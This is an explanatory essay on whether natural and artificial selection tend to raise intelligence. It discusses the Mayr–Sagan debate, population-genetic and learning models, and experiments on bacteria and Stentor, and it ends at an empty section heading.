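# Survival without increasing intelligence in organisms, robots and AI systems

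## The question and its terms

Intelligence is how well a system uses information to solve varied problems, including by learning, memory and choice. Most living things have little of it. Bacteria, plants and fungi live without nervous systems, and some animals have simpler brains than their ancestors had. Biologists have long disagreed about whether natural selection tends to raise intelligence, and if so how often and under what conditions. The question also matters in practice for robots and AI systems, because people keep the ones that do well and drop the rest, and many expect this selection to produce ever more capable machines.

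The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr and the astronomer Carl Sagan set out two sides of the disagreement in a 1995 exchange about SETI, the search for radio signals from other civilisations. The exchange first appeared in a specialist newsletter, and The Planetary Society's *The Planetary Report* reprinted it in 1996 as *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan*.

Mayr argued mostly by counting how rarely intelligence had evolved. Life began about 3.8 billion years ago, and for 2 billion years it consisted only of prokaryotes, cells without a nucleus. Mayr estimated that they split into 50 to 100 lineages, none of which became intelligent. Animals later branched into 60 to 80 major groups. One of these, the chordates, led to what Mayr called genuine intelligence, and within it a single order of mammals out of about 24 led to high intelligence, the kind that can found a civilisation. Mayr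 estimated that perhaps 50 billion species had ever lived, based on 30 million living species and an average species lifetime of 100,000 years, but admitted that this was speculation. At that rate of turnover, 50 billion species would need only about 170 million years. Only one species built civilisations, and Mayr wrote that the others "get along fine without high intelligence".

Sagan agreed that evolution has no foresight, but held that, all else equal, "it is better to be smart than to be stupid", and that the fossil record showed an overall trend toward intelligence. He also disputed the count of one in 50 billion, arguing that prokaryotes are our ancestors and so, in a sense, did evolve intelligence. He added that if Earth is a fair sample of planets, it supports optimism about intelligence elsewhere, since it produced a technological species and still has 5 billion years left. If Earth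 is not a fair sample, we can't use the count to infer anything about other planets.

The point about ancestors is weak. In *Paleontological Tests*, the astrobiologist Charles Lineweaver (2007) replied that Mayr meant the microbes whose lineages had already split from ours, and those add up to some 3 billion years of evolution without high intelligence. Sagan's dilemma about samples is much stronger, though it concerns other planets more than what selection does on Earth.

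Mayr offered two possible reasons for the rarity: selection might not favour high intelligence at all, or high intelligence might be extraordinarily difficult to acquire. The count is consistent with both, because if difficulty is the reason, selection could favour every small gain in intelligence and civilisations would still be rare. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* sets out the view that complex life came late because it had to pass through several very unlikely steps, along with rival views that the steps were likely but slow. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) questions whether human intelligence is singular enough to need such an explanation, since crows and several mammals outside the primates also use tools.

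The count also depends on how much ability qualifies as intelligence. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes work in which biologists tracked brain cells through the embryonic development of chickens, mice and geckos. Birds and mammals ended up with similar circuits, but the circuits formed at different times and in different regions of the embryonic brain, which suggests that complex cognition evolved separately in the two groups. Octopuses evolved it independently of both. Mayr's figure of one is therefore correct if intelligence means the ability to build a civilisation, but too low if solving puzzles or using tools is enough.

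### Four claims

Mayr and Sagan sometimes talked past each other because each used evidence for one claim to argue about another. It helps to write the claims down separately, with a fourth that concerns machines:

- (a) A system can persist without much intelligence.
- (b) Selection usually favours more intelligence.
- (c) The most intelligent thing alive tends to become more intelligent over time.
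- (d) Pressure applied to machines will make them more capable.

Mayr's bacteria and fungi are excellent evidence that organisms can persist without much intelligence. Their survival does not prove that selection fails to favour intelligence, because those lineages may never have had a usable variation towards greater intelligence. Sagan's fossil trend, if real, shows that the brainiest animals have become brainier, which does not by itself establish that intelligence is a general advantage.

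Lineweaver gives a good example of why the second inference fails. Elephants have longer noses than their living relatives, and their ancestors' noses get shorter the further back one looks, so the longest nose has become longer over time. Yet most other animals do well with short noses, and nobody concludes that selection usually favours long ones.

The same can hold for intelligence. Suppose 100 lineages of animals all survive for several million years, most of them without much intelligence. Selection keeps intelligence where it is in 80 lineages, lowers it in 19 and raises it in one. Selection therefore does not usually favour more intelligence, even though the most intelligent animal alive at the end is well ahead of anything that lived at the start. The maximum could rise even without that one lineage, because in a passive trend lineages simply spread away from a lower limit. We need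 evidence to tell how closely real life resembles this example, but the downward cases do exist. Nautilus' *The Virtue of Being Simple* (2026) mentions clams and oysters, which descend from snail-like animals with heads, and tapeworms, which became simpler as they adapted to life inside a host.

The claim about machines does not depend on whether evolution tends to raise intelligence in animals. In breeder selection, people set the criteria for what gets copied. Engineers who test ten systems and copy the one that solves the most problems are selecting for capability, and this could raise capability even if selection in the wild almost never raised intelligence. If machines instead spread because they are cheap or copy themselves easily, even a strong general tendency toward intelligence in animals would be poor evidence that machines will become more capable.

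### Selection, fitness and persistence

Natural selection has few requirements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* quotes a well-known 1978 statement of them by the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals of a species must differ from one another, some of that variation must be heritable, so that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals, and different variants must leave different numbers of offspring. In Darwin's example, long-legged wolves catch more prey and leave more young, which inherit the long legs, so the trait spreads. Philosophers have found exceptions to these requirements and argue about their wording, but no version includes intelligence or any kind of progress.

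A textbook model of a gene with two versions, *A* and *a*, shows how much depends on circumstances. Let p be the share of *A* in the population and q = 1 − p the share of *a*. Let w₂, w₁ and w₀ be the fitness of animals with two copies of *A*, one copy and none. Then the share of *A* in the next generation is

p′ = (w₂p² + w₁pq) / (w₂p² + 2w₁pq + w₀q²)

If *A* starts at 10% and the three fitnesses are 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, it rises to about 10.9% after one generation and keeps rising. In a place where the same gene is a burden and the fitnesses are reversed, *A* falls from 10% to about 9.2% in one generation and keeps falling. If animals with one copy are fitter than those with two or none, selection keeps both versions in the population at a stable ratio. The equation would be the same if *A* were a gene for faster learning, because learning enters it only through its effect on the number of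 offspring.

Fitness here means expected reproductive success. If it meant actual reproductive success, the claim that the fittest leave the most offspring would be true by definition and explain nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* describes the usual solution, which is to treat fitness as a tendency: x is fitter than y in environment E if x has a better than even chance of leaving more offspring than y. Chance can then make a fit organism fail or an unfit one survive, so the survival of a clever species does not prove that cleverness saved it. The definition must also account for variation in the number of offspring. A line that doubles every year grows fourfold in two years, while a line that alternates between one and three offspring per parent has the same yearly average but grows only threefold. For a machine or a program, the counterpart of fitness is the rate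 at which people or other machines copy it or keep it in use.

The definition has to refer to an environment, as songbirds show. *Evolutionary Divergence in Brain Size between Migratory and Resident Birds* reports that migratory species tend to have smaller brains for their body size than resident ones, and its reconstruction of their ancestry suggests that migration itself selected for smaller brains. *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands* describes the opposite change in birds that settled on islands. A rule about brain size based on only one of these groups might not hold for the other.

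Eugene Robin, a physiologist at Stanford, made an early case along these lines in a 1973 paper called "The Evolutionary Advantages of Being Stupid". Robin objected to equating intelligence with evolutionary superiority, a habit that places humans at the top, and borrowed Isaac Asimov's question of whether a man or an oyster is fitter. If the sea covered the Earth, the oyster would be. *Is there an evolutionary advantage to being 'stupid'?* (Life Lines, 2017) recounts Robin's biological examples, which came from diving. A mammal with a small brain for its body can stay under water longer. Some turtles can dive for more than a week, while their brains reduce their activity and make energy without oxygen, and turtles have been around for over 200 million years.

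The diving argument assumes that a smaller or quieter brain means a less intelligent animal, and that assumption is far from certain. Robin's conclusion was also modest. Under some conditions, Robin wrote, "It might be more useful to be 'stupid' rather than 'intelligent.'" That leaves room for conditions in which intelligence is more useful. In a 2000 interview quoted in PBS's *Is Intelligent Life Inevitable?*, Mayr pointed to the number of beetle species and then said, "It doesn't pay to be smart." The number of beetle species is better evidence for Robin's limited claim than for Mayr's general one.

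"Persistence" is also ambiguous. An individual persists by staying alive, a lineage by leaving descendants, and a design for as long as things built to it exist. A lineage or design can outlast the individuals that belong to it. No single cyanobacterium (a photosynthetic bacterium) lives for long, but living forms look much like fossils 950 million years old, so both the lineage and the design have lasted. A robot may break within a year while its control program runs unchanged in thousands of others.

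Mixing up these levels can lead to wrong conclusions about brains. *Sacculina*, a barnacle that lives as a parasite on crabs, swims freely as a larva and uses a small brain to find a suitable crab and a place to attach. It then injects a mass of cells into the crab and leaves the brain behind. The adult persists without a brain, but the lineage depends in every generation on a larva that has one.

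*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) treats Lewontin's recipe as one case of a wider process of selection that can also occur without reproduction. It counts neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI, among the examples. On that view, a single network can adapt under selection without a population of networks. We still could not tell from a rise in its score whether anyone will keep using it.

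### Measuring intelligence

It is usually fairly easy to tell whether something has persisted, but hard to compare its intelligence with that of something very different, so researchers rely on proxies for intelligence.

The most direct proxy for intelligence is how well an animal performs on a problem set by an experimenter. But animals have different senses and limbs, so a low score may reflect the body. Barton and Barrett (2025) give a human example in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*. Infants who are sitting down may fail a standard test of whether they understand that a hidden object still exists, but pass it when an experimenter stands them up or puts weights on their arms at the right moment. The psychologist Macphail argued that, once one allows for differences in perception and movement, there is too little evidence to reject the hypothesis that all nonhuman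 species are equally intelligent. Barton and Barrett think one cannot allow for these differences, because sensing and moving are part of how an animal thinks. They conclude that intelligence as a single, portable quantity is not a useful basis for comparing species.

If they are right, "selection usually favours more intelligence" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies which ability is meant. One can accept this and still study the subject. The problem is serious when comparing a fly with an octopus, but much smaller within one species, since a fast-learning fly and a slow-learning fly have much the same body.

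Brain size has the advantage that researchers can estimate it from fossils. Larger animals tend to have larger brains, so researchers often use relative brain size, which compares an animal's brain mass with the brain mass expected for its body size. Neither absolute nor relative brain size tracks ability closely. The neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün told Quanta Magazine that a bird with a 10-gram brain does much the same things as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one. Lineweaver notes that dolphins have had very large brains for their body size for about 20 million years without building a radio telescope, but an animal that lives under water and has no hands might not build one however intelligent it was.

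Some researchers prefer to count neurons. In 2023 the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimated forebrain neuron numbers in dinosaurs from the shape of their skull cavities, and proposed that *Tyrannosaurus rex* shared key cognitive features with monkeys and apes. Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, reject the inference because neuron numbers rise with body mass in birds and mammals, so a high count in a huge animal needs no special cognitive explanation, and because some fish with small brains have abilities comparable to those of large-brained animals. Their critics, who disagree with them on much else, agree that neuron estimates for dinosaurs are too unreliable to support claims about cognition. Barton and Barrett compare the search for the right brain measure to an argument over whether engine size or the number of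 cylinders best describes an engine.

For AI systems, the common proxy for intelligence is a benchmark score, the result on a fixed set of questions or tasks. Brain anatomy is irrelevant here, but the choice of tasks matters more. Barton and Barrett discuss the roboticist Rodney Brooks's observation that early AI research took its tasks, such as algebra and geometry problems, from things that humans do. Researchers had already reduced each problem to its essentials before giving it to a machine, and according to Brooks, that reduction was most of the intelligent work. A benchmark score is good evidence of how a system will perform on tasks like those in the benchmark, but weaker evidence of how it will perform on a task that nobody has simplified beforehand. It also does not measure how long a system will stay in use.

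## Models of when greater intelligence pays

Once researchers have chosen a measure of intelligence for a species, such as a score on a learning task, they can ask how selection changes its average. The population geneticist George Price found an equation that splits the change in this average from one generation to the next into two parts. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives the equation in a few lines before adapting the theory to AI systems that design their successors.

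### The Price equation

Sort a population into types. Type i makes up a share xᵢ of the population, has the score zᵢ and leaves wᵢ offspring on average. The mean number of offspring across the whole population is w̄, so parents of type i supply a share sᵢ = xᵢwᵢ/w̄ of the next generation. If their offspring have an average score of zᵢ′, the new mean is the sum of sᵢzᵢ′ over all types. Subtracting the old mean and rearranging gives

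change in mean score = Cov(w/w̄, z) + Σ sᵢ(zᵢ′ − zᵢ)

The first term is the covariance between score and relative fitness. It is positive if animals with higher scores tend to leave more offspring and negative if they tend to leave fewer. The second term is the average change in score from parent to offspring, with large families counting for more. This term is negative if mutation damages a trait more often than it improves it.

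Suppose half of a population scores 90 and half scores 110, and that low scorers leave 1.0 offspring each while high scorers leave 1.1. Selection then raises the mean from 100 to about 100.5. But if mutation makes offspring score half a point below their parents on average, the mean barely changes, even though the more intelligent animals still have 10% more young. The equation alone is not enough to determine whether mutation lowers intelligence that much, but there are plausibly many ways for mutation to damage a trait that depends on many genes.

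Replacing the score with fitness itself gives a version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Without mutation, mean fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the mean fitness, and a variance is never negative. The theorem doesn't imply that intelligence increases. If the low scorers in the example were the ones with 1.1 offspring, mean fitness would rise by the same amount, but the mean score would fall by half a point.

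A positive covariance doesn't prove that intelligence is useful, either. If large animals leave more offspring and also score higher, the average score will rise because it is correlated with size. And because the equation holds for any population, it doesn't show which sign the covariance usually has. To predict the sign, we need a model of how intelligence both helps and harms an animal.

### A break-even rule for learning

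The simplest such model compares two animals that face the same choice. One has a fixed response, which is right with probability p. The other learns, and is right with probability q. A right response is worth b, and learning costs c in the same units. The first animal earns pb on average and the second earns qb − c, so learning wins when

(q − p)b > c

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a correct response is worth b = 10, learning reduces the payoff by c = 1, and the learner is right with probability q = 0.95. If the fixed response is right with probability p = 0.90, the learner's greater accuracy adds only 0.5, so the fixed response does better. If p = 0.60, greater accuracy adds 3.5 and learning does better. The two tie at p = 0.85. The learner makes fewer mistakes in all three cases, even when the fixed response has the higher payoff.

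The cost c includes tissue, energy, time and any mistakes the animal makes while learning. A blowfly's retina alone uses 8% of the fly's energy, according to Turner, Morgan and Griffiths in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*. Single cells bear such costs too, but Pla-Mauri and Solé (2026) argue in *Engineering Basal Cognition* that the benefits can outweigh them, because a cell that stores information about the past can better predict what is coming.

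The break-even rule treats all mistakes as equally bad. Turner and colleagues drop that assumption in a model of a jellyfish that escapes predators by swimming fast. A jellyfish with no sensor can simply swim briskly all the time. One with a touch sensor saves energy by slowing down when no predator is near, but sometimes it misses a predator. In simplified notation, their condition for the sensor to pay is

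Sr − Lm > k

Here S is what the jellyfish could save by slowing down whenever it is safe, and r is the share of safe occasions on which it does so. L is what it would lose by missing every predator, m is the share of predators it misses, and k is what it gives up to have the sensor.

Suppose S = 4.5 and L = 10, which are again invented numbers. A jellyfish with a poor sensor might slow down on 80% of safe occasions and miss 40% of predators. It then does worse by 0.4 than one that never stops swimming, even before subtracting the resources needed to build and run the sensor. If the jellyfish instead flees at fainter touches, so that it slows down on only 60% of safe occasions and misses 20% of predators, the same sensor puts it ahead by 0.7 before subtracting those resources. The first sensors to evolve were probably poor, and Turner and colleagues conclude that such sensors could spread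 only if the animal's way of responding made up for their errors.

*A Paradoxical Evolutionary Mechanism in Stochastically Switching Environments* (Cheong, Tan and colleagues, 2016) presents a model in which selection favours the less accurate sensor under certain kinds of environmental randomness, even when the better information is free of bias.

### Change between generations and within a life

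The break-even rule takes p and q as given. In 1991 the behavioural ecologist David Stephens proposed a model that relates the value of learning to the timing of change. In his model, learning is an advantage when events change between generations but are regular within one, according to *On the Evolution of Learning* (Bergman and Feldman, 1994).

A bird might have to choose between red and blue berries, one of which is poisonous. If the red ones are always poisonous, selection will build in an aversion to red, and p will be close to 1. If the poisonous colour changes at random from one generation to the next, an inherited preference is right only half the time, while a bird that samples a few berries early on can be right for the rest of its life. If the colour changes at random every day, what the bird learned yesterday doesn't help it today, and q also falls to a half. Learning is therefore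 favoured when the right choice changes between generations but stays the same within a lifetime. *Origins of Knowledge* describes how Dunlap and Stephens later tested this prediction on fruit flies.

Kozielska and Weissing (2024), in *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, simulated this in more biological detail. Each of 1,000 animals inherited a small neural network that predicted the quality of food from a cue such as colour. An animal could spend the first part of its life sampling food and adjusting its network, and it spent the rest choosing among five items at a time. Each step spent learning left one fewer for eating, and animals that gathered more energy had more offspring. The link between cue and quality changed every 1, 10 or 100 generations.

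Efficient learning evolved readily, but less so when the environment was nearly constant or when lives were short. The effect of lifespan is easy to see in the break-even rule, because an animal with many choices ahead can spread c over all of them. Less expectedly, once learning had evolved, the frequency of change made little difference to how long the animals spent learning, and those that spent longer did not always choose better.

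Stephens's first condition may be too strict. Dridi and Lehmann (2015), in *Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning*, point out that earlier models usually matched learners against animals that could perform only one action. Real animals inherit different responses to different situations, and these can work well enough when there are few situations. In Dridi and Lehmann's model, an animal has a limited number of memory slots. Some can hold inherited responses, which are present at birth and always right, and others can hold responses that the animal learns and later forgets.

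Suppose an animal has ten memory slots, each of which can hold an inherited response or be used for learning. If the world contains only ten kinds of situation, ten inherited responses cover them all and learning adds nothing. If it contains 1,000, they cover 1%. Now suppose the animal meets these situations five at a time, in long stretches, and forgets anything it has not met in its last ten encounters. Once it has settled into a stretch, an animal that uses all ten slots for learning will remember about 89% of what it meets. Learning can therefore be useful even when parents and offspring live in exactly the same world, provided that the world is too varied to fit into inherited memory and has some regularity within the animal's life.

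Selection can also fail to produce flexibility when flexibility would be better. *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against* reports simulations in which selection was strong and the environment seldom changed. The populations kept re-adapting genetically to the current environment, although individuals that could adjust to all the environments would have had higher fitness over the whole period.

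### Sensing the environment or switching at random

A population can cope with change without any individual learning or sensing anything. In what biologists call bet-hedging, some *E. coli* cells switch at random into a slow-growing state in which antibiotics are less likely to kill them. These cells reproduce less than the others in normal times, but they keep the lineage going if an antibiotic arrives.

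In 2005 Edo Kussell and Stanislas Leibler worked out when cells do better by sensing their environment than by switching states at random. In their model, each environment has one state in which cells grow fastest. Sensing cells detect the environment and switch to that state, but the sensing machinery constantly slows their growth. Cells that switch at random don't have this machinery, but some of them are always in the wrong state. After each change of environment, both kinds of population grow more slowly until most of their cells are in the right state again.

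The best random switchers switch from state j to state i at a rate equal to the probability that environment i follows environment j, divided by the average duration of environment j. Selection can adjust the rates towards these values over many generations, so the population comes to carry information about its surroundings that no single cell has gathered.

In the simplest case, every environment lasts for a time τ on average, and the right state grows faster than any other by an amount Δ. Sensing is then worthwhile if its cost c, measured as lost growth rate, satisfies

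c < (1/τ)[1 + ln(Δτ/2) − ln(1 + Δ/H) + I]

H is the rate at which sensing cells switch to the right state. I is the entropy of the environment, which measures how hard it is to guess which environment will come next. A sensor can slow growth more and still benefit the cell if the cell responds quickly or its surroundings are unpredictable. The tolerable slowdown is smaller if environments last a long time, because the sensor slows growth all the time but helps only when the environment changes.

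Suppose Δ is 1 per hour, H is 10 per hour, and two environments alternate. If each lasts 100 hours on average, a sensor is worth having if it costs less than about 0.048 per hour. If each lasts 1,000 hours, the limit drops to 0.007. With eleven environments, where any of the other ten is equally likely to come next, the limit for an average of 100 hours rises to 0.071.

The formula assumes that each environment lasts long enough for the population to settle, so it doesn't cover very rapid change. *Asymptotic Cellular Growth Rate as the Effective Information Utilization Rate* (2013) reports that responding to the environment becomes harmful when conditions change faster than cells can respond, because the cells are always preparing for conditions that have passed.

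Experiments on yeast support the part of the theory about switching rates. *Bacterial growth* (2018) describes how Acar and colleagues grew yeast that switched state at random. Fast switchers grew better when the two environments lasted 20 and 37 hours, and slow switchers grew better when both lasted 96 hours. These experiments did not compare switching with sensing, so Kussell and Leibler's limit on how much a sensor can slow growth and still be favored needs separate evidence.

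Random switching can also depend indirectly on the environment. If fast growth makes a cell's current state more stable, cells switch mainly when they are doing badly, and the population gets much of the benefit of a sensor without building one. Dedicated sensing then has to provide an even larger advantage to be worthwhile. Detecting a chemical is much simpler than solving varied problems, but a larger brain must likewise outperform the best alternative that needs fewer resources, not just an animal that does nothing.

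### Survival of the flattest

In the Price equation, mutation can cancel a gain from selection. At high mutation rates, it can also reverse the outcome of competition between two types. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) explains this with two genotypes. Genotype 1 has higher fitness than genotype 2 (w₁ > w₂) but loses a larger fraction of its offspring to mutation (μ₁ > μ₂). In the long run, the genotype with the higher replacement rate wins. This rate, w(1 − μ), is the number of unmutated offspring per parent.

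Let w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 2, and let genotype 1 lose twice as large a fraction as genotype 2. If the losses are 20% and 10%, the replacement rates are 2.4 and 1.8, and genotype 1 wins. With losses of 50% and 25%, both rates are 1.5. With losses of 60% and 30%, the rates are 1.2 and 1.4, and genotype 2 wins.

Biologists call this survival of the flattest. They picture fitness as a landscape in which neighbouring points are genotypes one mutation apart. A genotype that tolerates mutation sits on a broad, flat hill, while a fragile one sits on a narrow peak.

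*Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001) reports a direct test with self-copying computer programs. The experimenters took 40 ancestors and evolved two populations from each, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the pairs, the program that dominated at the low rate copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as the one that dominated at the high rate. The experimenters then had the two programs in each of these pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the slower copier won once the mutation rate was high enough.

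*The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* recommends counting tolerance of mutation as part of fitness, alongside speed of copying. On that definition, the flattest type wins because it is the fittest, so the name "survival of the flattest" is misleading in suggesting that the fittest lose.

Fragility matters more for traits that depend on many genes. Harris gives a formula for a population on a smooth peak, where d is the number of independent directions in which mutation can move a genotype:

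long-run growth = peak fitness × [2/(2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(d/2)

The quantity ν is the square of the ratio of typical mutation size to the peak's width. If a typical mutation is a tenth of the peak's width, ν is 0.01. Long-run growth is then about 90% of peak fitness with two directions, but 37% with 20. If intelligence needs many more finely adjusted genes than a fixed response does, it must bring a much larger benefit to survive at the same mutation rate.

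The argument depends mostly on that "if", since none of these models includes intelligence. A narrow peak might also become easier to stay on. Mehra and Hintze (2024), in *Reducing Epistasis and Pleiotropy Can Avoid the Survival of the Flattest Tragedy*, simulated organisms on a high, narrow peak and found that they could stay there if their genes interacted less and each affected fewer traits. Learning might even broaden a peak, because an animal that can learn a skill may cope with a mutation that spoils the inherited version. Survival of the flattest also requires a high mutation rate, so it probably matters more for RNA viruses than for most animals.

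### The case for a general rise

In all of these models, the advantage of intelligence depends on conditions. One can still expect intelligence to rise if evolution itself keeps producing conditions that favor it.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's environmental complexity thesis is the starting point. It holds that the function of cognition is to help an agent deal with complexity in its environment (*Naturalism and teleology*, 2012). The thesis is about why minds exist and, as a Times Higher Education review noted, does not depend on any particular theory of how they work. In *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis*, Seth defends a version in which complex behaviour, or complex machinery behind it, serves to produce suitable responses to a variable environment.

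Evidence from bacteria offers some support. *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition* (2017) reports that microbiologists already treat the number of signalling proteins in a bacterium's genome as a sign of how complex its surroundings are, but warns that the number alone is not always a reliable guide to how complex its behaviour is.

The thesis predicts a rise in intelligence only if environments become more complex over time. A trait's function does not by itself imply that the trait will increase; hearts pump blood, but it does not follow that they keep getting stronger. Godfrey-Smith links the thesis to Herbert Spencer, who believed in laws of progressive change, and John Dewey, who distrusted guarantees of progress. Dewey nevertheless thought that intelligence works by transforming environments, so intelligent animals may make the world more demanding for one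 another.

The complexity scientist Carlos Gershenson argues in *Intelligence as information processing* (2021) that evolution naturally tends to increase intelligence in brains, swarms and machines. In his account, more complex ecosystems select for organisms that process more information, and these organisms then make ecosystems more complex. Gershenson presents this as a generalisation of Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis, in which larger and more complicated groups favour animals that can recognise individuals and remember whom to trust, and those abilities make still more complicated groups possible.

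The feedback is plausible, but the argument includes no numbers, so we can't tell whether the benefit grows faster than the resources required at each turn of the loop. Gershenson concedes that these requirements set limits, and that individuals can offload work onto their group or surroundings and become less capable themselves. A colony could then process more information while each member processed less, so whether intelligence had risen would depend on whether we measured the colony or its members.

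An earlier paper, *The World as Evolving Information* (Gershenson, 2007), makes the weaker claim that complexity increases by drift, because there is usually room for something slightly more complex than what already exists. Evolution does not have to favour complexity for this to happen. Such a passive trend would not be evidence that selection usually favours intelligence.

Arms races are the most promising source of lasting pressure for greater intelligence, because each rival's intelligence is part of the other's environment. A fox that learns new hunting tricks makes a rabbit's fixed escape route less reliable, so p in the break-even rule falls for the rabbit even if the landscape, weather and food supply stay the same. If rabbits respond by becoming better at learning, the fox's old tricks start to fail too.

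A toy contest shows the strength and limits of this pressure. Two animals compete for prizes worth 10 each, and each wins half of them when they are equally intelligent. Every unit of intelligence above the rival's raises the chance of winning by five percentage points, which adds 0.5 to average winnings. If each unit uses up 0.3, adding one more is always worthwhile, and both animals keep adding units without either getting ahead. Once each has 17 units, though, its intelligence uses up 5.1 while its winnings average 5, so an animal would do better by giving up the contest.

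For an arms race to favour greater intelligence, the two sides must also be competing on intelligence. A rabbit can answer a cleverer fox by running faster or having more young, and Turner and colleagues mention poison as a defence that works without any information. According to Grove, life-history theory predicts that varied environments favour organisms with fast life cycles, but human ancestors evolved slower ones. Grove uses the environmental complexity thesis to resolve this conflict, proposing that a lineage that breeds slowly can cope with varied environments through cognition instead.

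### Open-ended pressure and levelling off

The pressure is open-ended only if each gain in intelligence leaves another gain worth making. In the toy contest, this would require prizes that grow as the rivals become more intelligent, or units that come to need fewer resources. A species might increase its prizes by using each new ability to reach new food, and might reduce the resources each unit needs by evolving more efficient neurons. There must also be a steady supply of heritable improvements, large enough to outweigh the damage from mutation.

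In a fixed environment, the pressure to become more intelligent fades as a learner approaches perfect accuracy. With b = 10, a learner that is right 95% of the time can gain at most another 0.5 by becoming perfect. Sensing imposes a related limit. *Asymptotic Cellular Growth Rate as the Effective Information Utilization Rate* describes models in which the extra growth that cells get from adjusting their response cannot exceed the capacity of the channel through which they receive information. More processing of the same sensory input therefore eventually stops helping.

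Selection pressure can also reverse. If an environment stops fluctuating, an inherited skill can replace one that each generation previously learned, and *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours* notes that this is more likely when learning takes a lot of resources. If learning takes few enough resources, the replacement may never happen.

Other animals can limit the benefit of greater intelligence as well as raise it. In standard models of social learning, an animal that copies others does well while copiers are rare, because most of the animals around it have put in the effort to gather fresh information. As copiers become more common, they copy one another more often and their information goes out of date. At equilibrium, a copier does no better than an animal that learns for itself.

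## Behaviour experiments on organisms without nervous systems

Single-celled organisms, like birds, face a trade-off between fixed responses and learning. For more than a century, biologists have tested whether organisms without neurons can remember, learn and choose. They have found good evidence of memory and habituation in several of these organisms, but evidence of associative learning is disputed in single cells and scarce in plants.

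### How *E. coli* finds food

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is about two micrometres long and swims by rotating a bundle of filaments called flagella. When the motors at their base turn anticlockwise, the filaments wind together and push the cell forward in a fairly straight run of about a second. The bundle separates when some of the motors turn clockwise, and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second, which leaves it pointing in a nearly random direction. The bacterium cannot steer towards food and can only change how long it swims before tumbling.

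A cell can climb a food gradient just by making longer runs when the concentration is rising. Suppose it moves along a line at 20 micrometres per second, and its runs last 1.5 seconds when the concentration is rising and 1 second otherwise. One run in each direction takes it 30 micrometres up the gradient and 20 down. Including two tumbles, this takes 2.7 seconds, so the cell drifts towards the food at almost two body lengths per second even though it picks its directions at random.

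To lengthen the right runs, the cell needs to detect whether the concentration is rising. The cell is too short to reliably compare the concentrations at its two ends, so it compares the current concentration with that of the recent past.

The comparison starts with receptors on the cell's surface, which keep an enzyme called CheA active while they are empty. CheA attaches phosphate to a small protein called CheY, which then binds to the motors and makes them turn clockwise, causing a tumble. When food molecules bind to the receptors, CheA becomes less active, another protein removes the phosphate from CheY, and tumbles become rarer within a fraction of a second.

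The cell attaches small chemical tags called methyl groups to its receptors. Without this process, called methylation, a cell in a rich broth would hardly ever tumble and could not respond to further increases in food. One enzyme adds the tags steadily, which makes the receptors more active. Another removes them faster when CheA is active. When food makes the receptors less active, removal slows, the tags build up, and activity returns to its usual level within seconds if the change was small. The tags therefore reflect the food concentration a few seconds ago, while the food molecules on the receptors reflect the current concentration.

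A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works as a memory. Suppose activity equals 50 plus methylation minus food, and methylation and food both start at zero. If food rises by 20, activity falls to 30 and the cell tumbles less. If methylation then closes a quarter of the remaining gap to 50 every second, activity is back to about 45 after five seconds. If the food then disappears, activity jumps to about 65 and the cell tumbles more than it did at the start, even though the food concentration is the same.

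In the 1980s Segall, Block and Berg attached single cells to glass by a flagellum and gave them short pulses of chemicals. They found that the cells in effect compare the chemical concentration over the last second with that over the three seconds before it. A much longer memory would help little. Collisions with water molecules turn a swimming cell off course within about ten seconds, so older information would be about a direction the cell is no longer moving in.

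*E. coli* thus has a very limited memory. Experience changes the concentration at which its receptors respond, but more food always means fewer tumbles. *Bioluminescence and Photoreception in Unicellular Organisms* (Timsit, Lescot and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers concluded that bacteria make decisions because of the way they combine several signals. Yet all of *E. coli*'s signals affect the activity of one enzyme, and some robots navigate with equally simple control.

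Georgia Tech's *Bacteria Can Learn and Form Memories Without a Brain* describes research in which bacteria adapted to changing environments using memories stored across generations. Such a memory helps the lineage survive, whether or not it helped the cell in which it formed.

### Avoidance in *Stentor*

*Stentor* is a trumpet-shaped, single-celled organism that lives in ponds and is large enough to see with the naked eye. It anchors itself to a surface and feeds by beating tiny hairs called cilia to draw water into its mouth. In 1906 the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings described what *Stentor roeseli* does when a stream of irritating particles reaches it. At first it bends away. If the particles keep coming, it reverses the beat of its cilia to push the particles away. If that fails, it contracts, and after repeated contractions it lets go of the surface and swims away.

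The order makes sense because the cell loses more with each response. Bending interrupts feeding very little, contracting stops it for a while, and leaving means giving up the site. If the cell always left at the first touch, it would abandon many good places, but if it only bent away, it might stay in a dangerous one.

Later researchers failed to reproduce the result and many biologists dismissed it, but the failed attempt had used a different species, *Stentor coeruleus*, which swims more. In 2019 Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena obtained the original species, squirted plastic beads at individual cells and filmed them. Lab Manager reports that few cells went through the whole sequence, but many showed parts of it in varying orders, and the researchers concluded that the hierarchy exists. The choice between contracting and letting go appeared random, with both equally likely.

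The experiment has two weaknesses. The researchers adjusted the timing of the pulses to each cell as they watched, so it is hard to match a particular response to a particular pulse. They also did not set aside time to observe each cell undisturbed. Still, the cells responded differently to similar stimulation depending on what had already happened, which a single reflex cannot explain. A fixed list of responses, combined with a chemical that builds up during irritation, might explain it.

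### Habituation to taps

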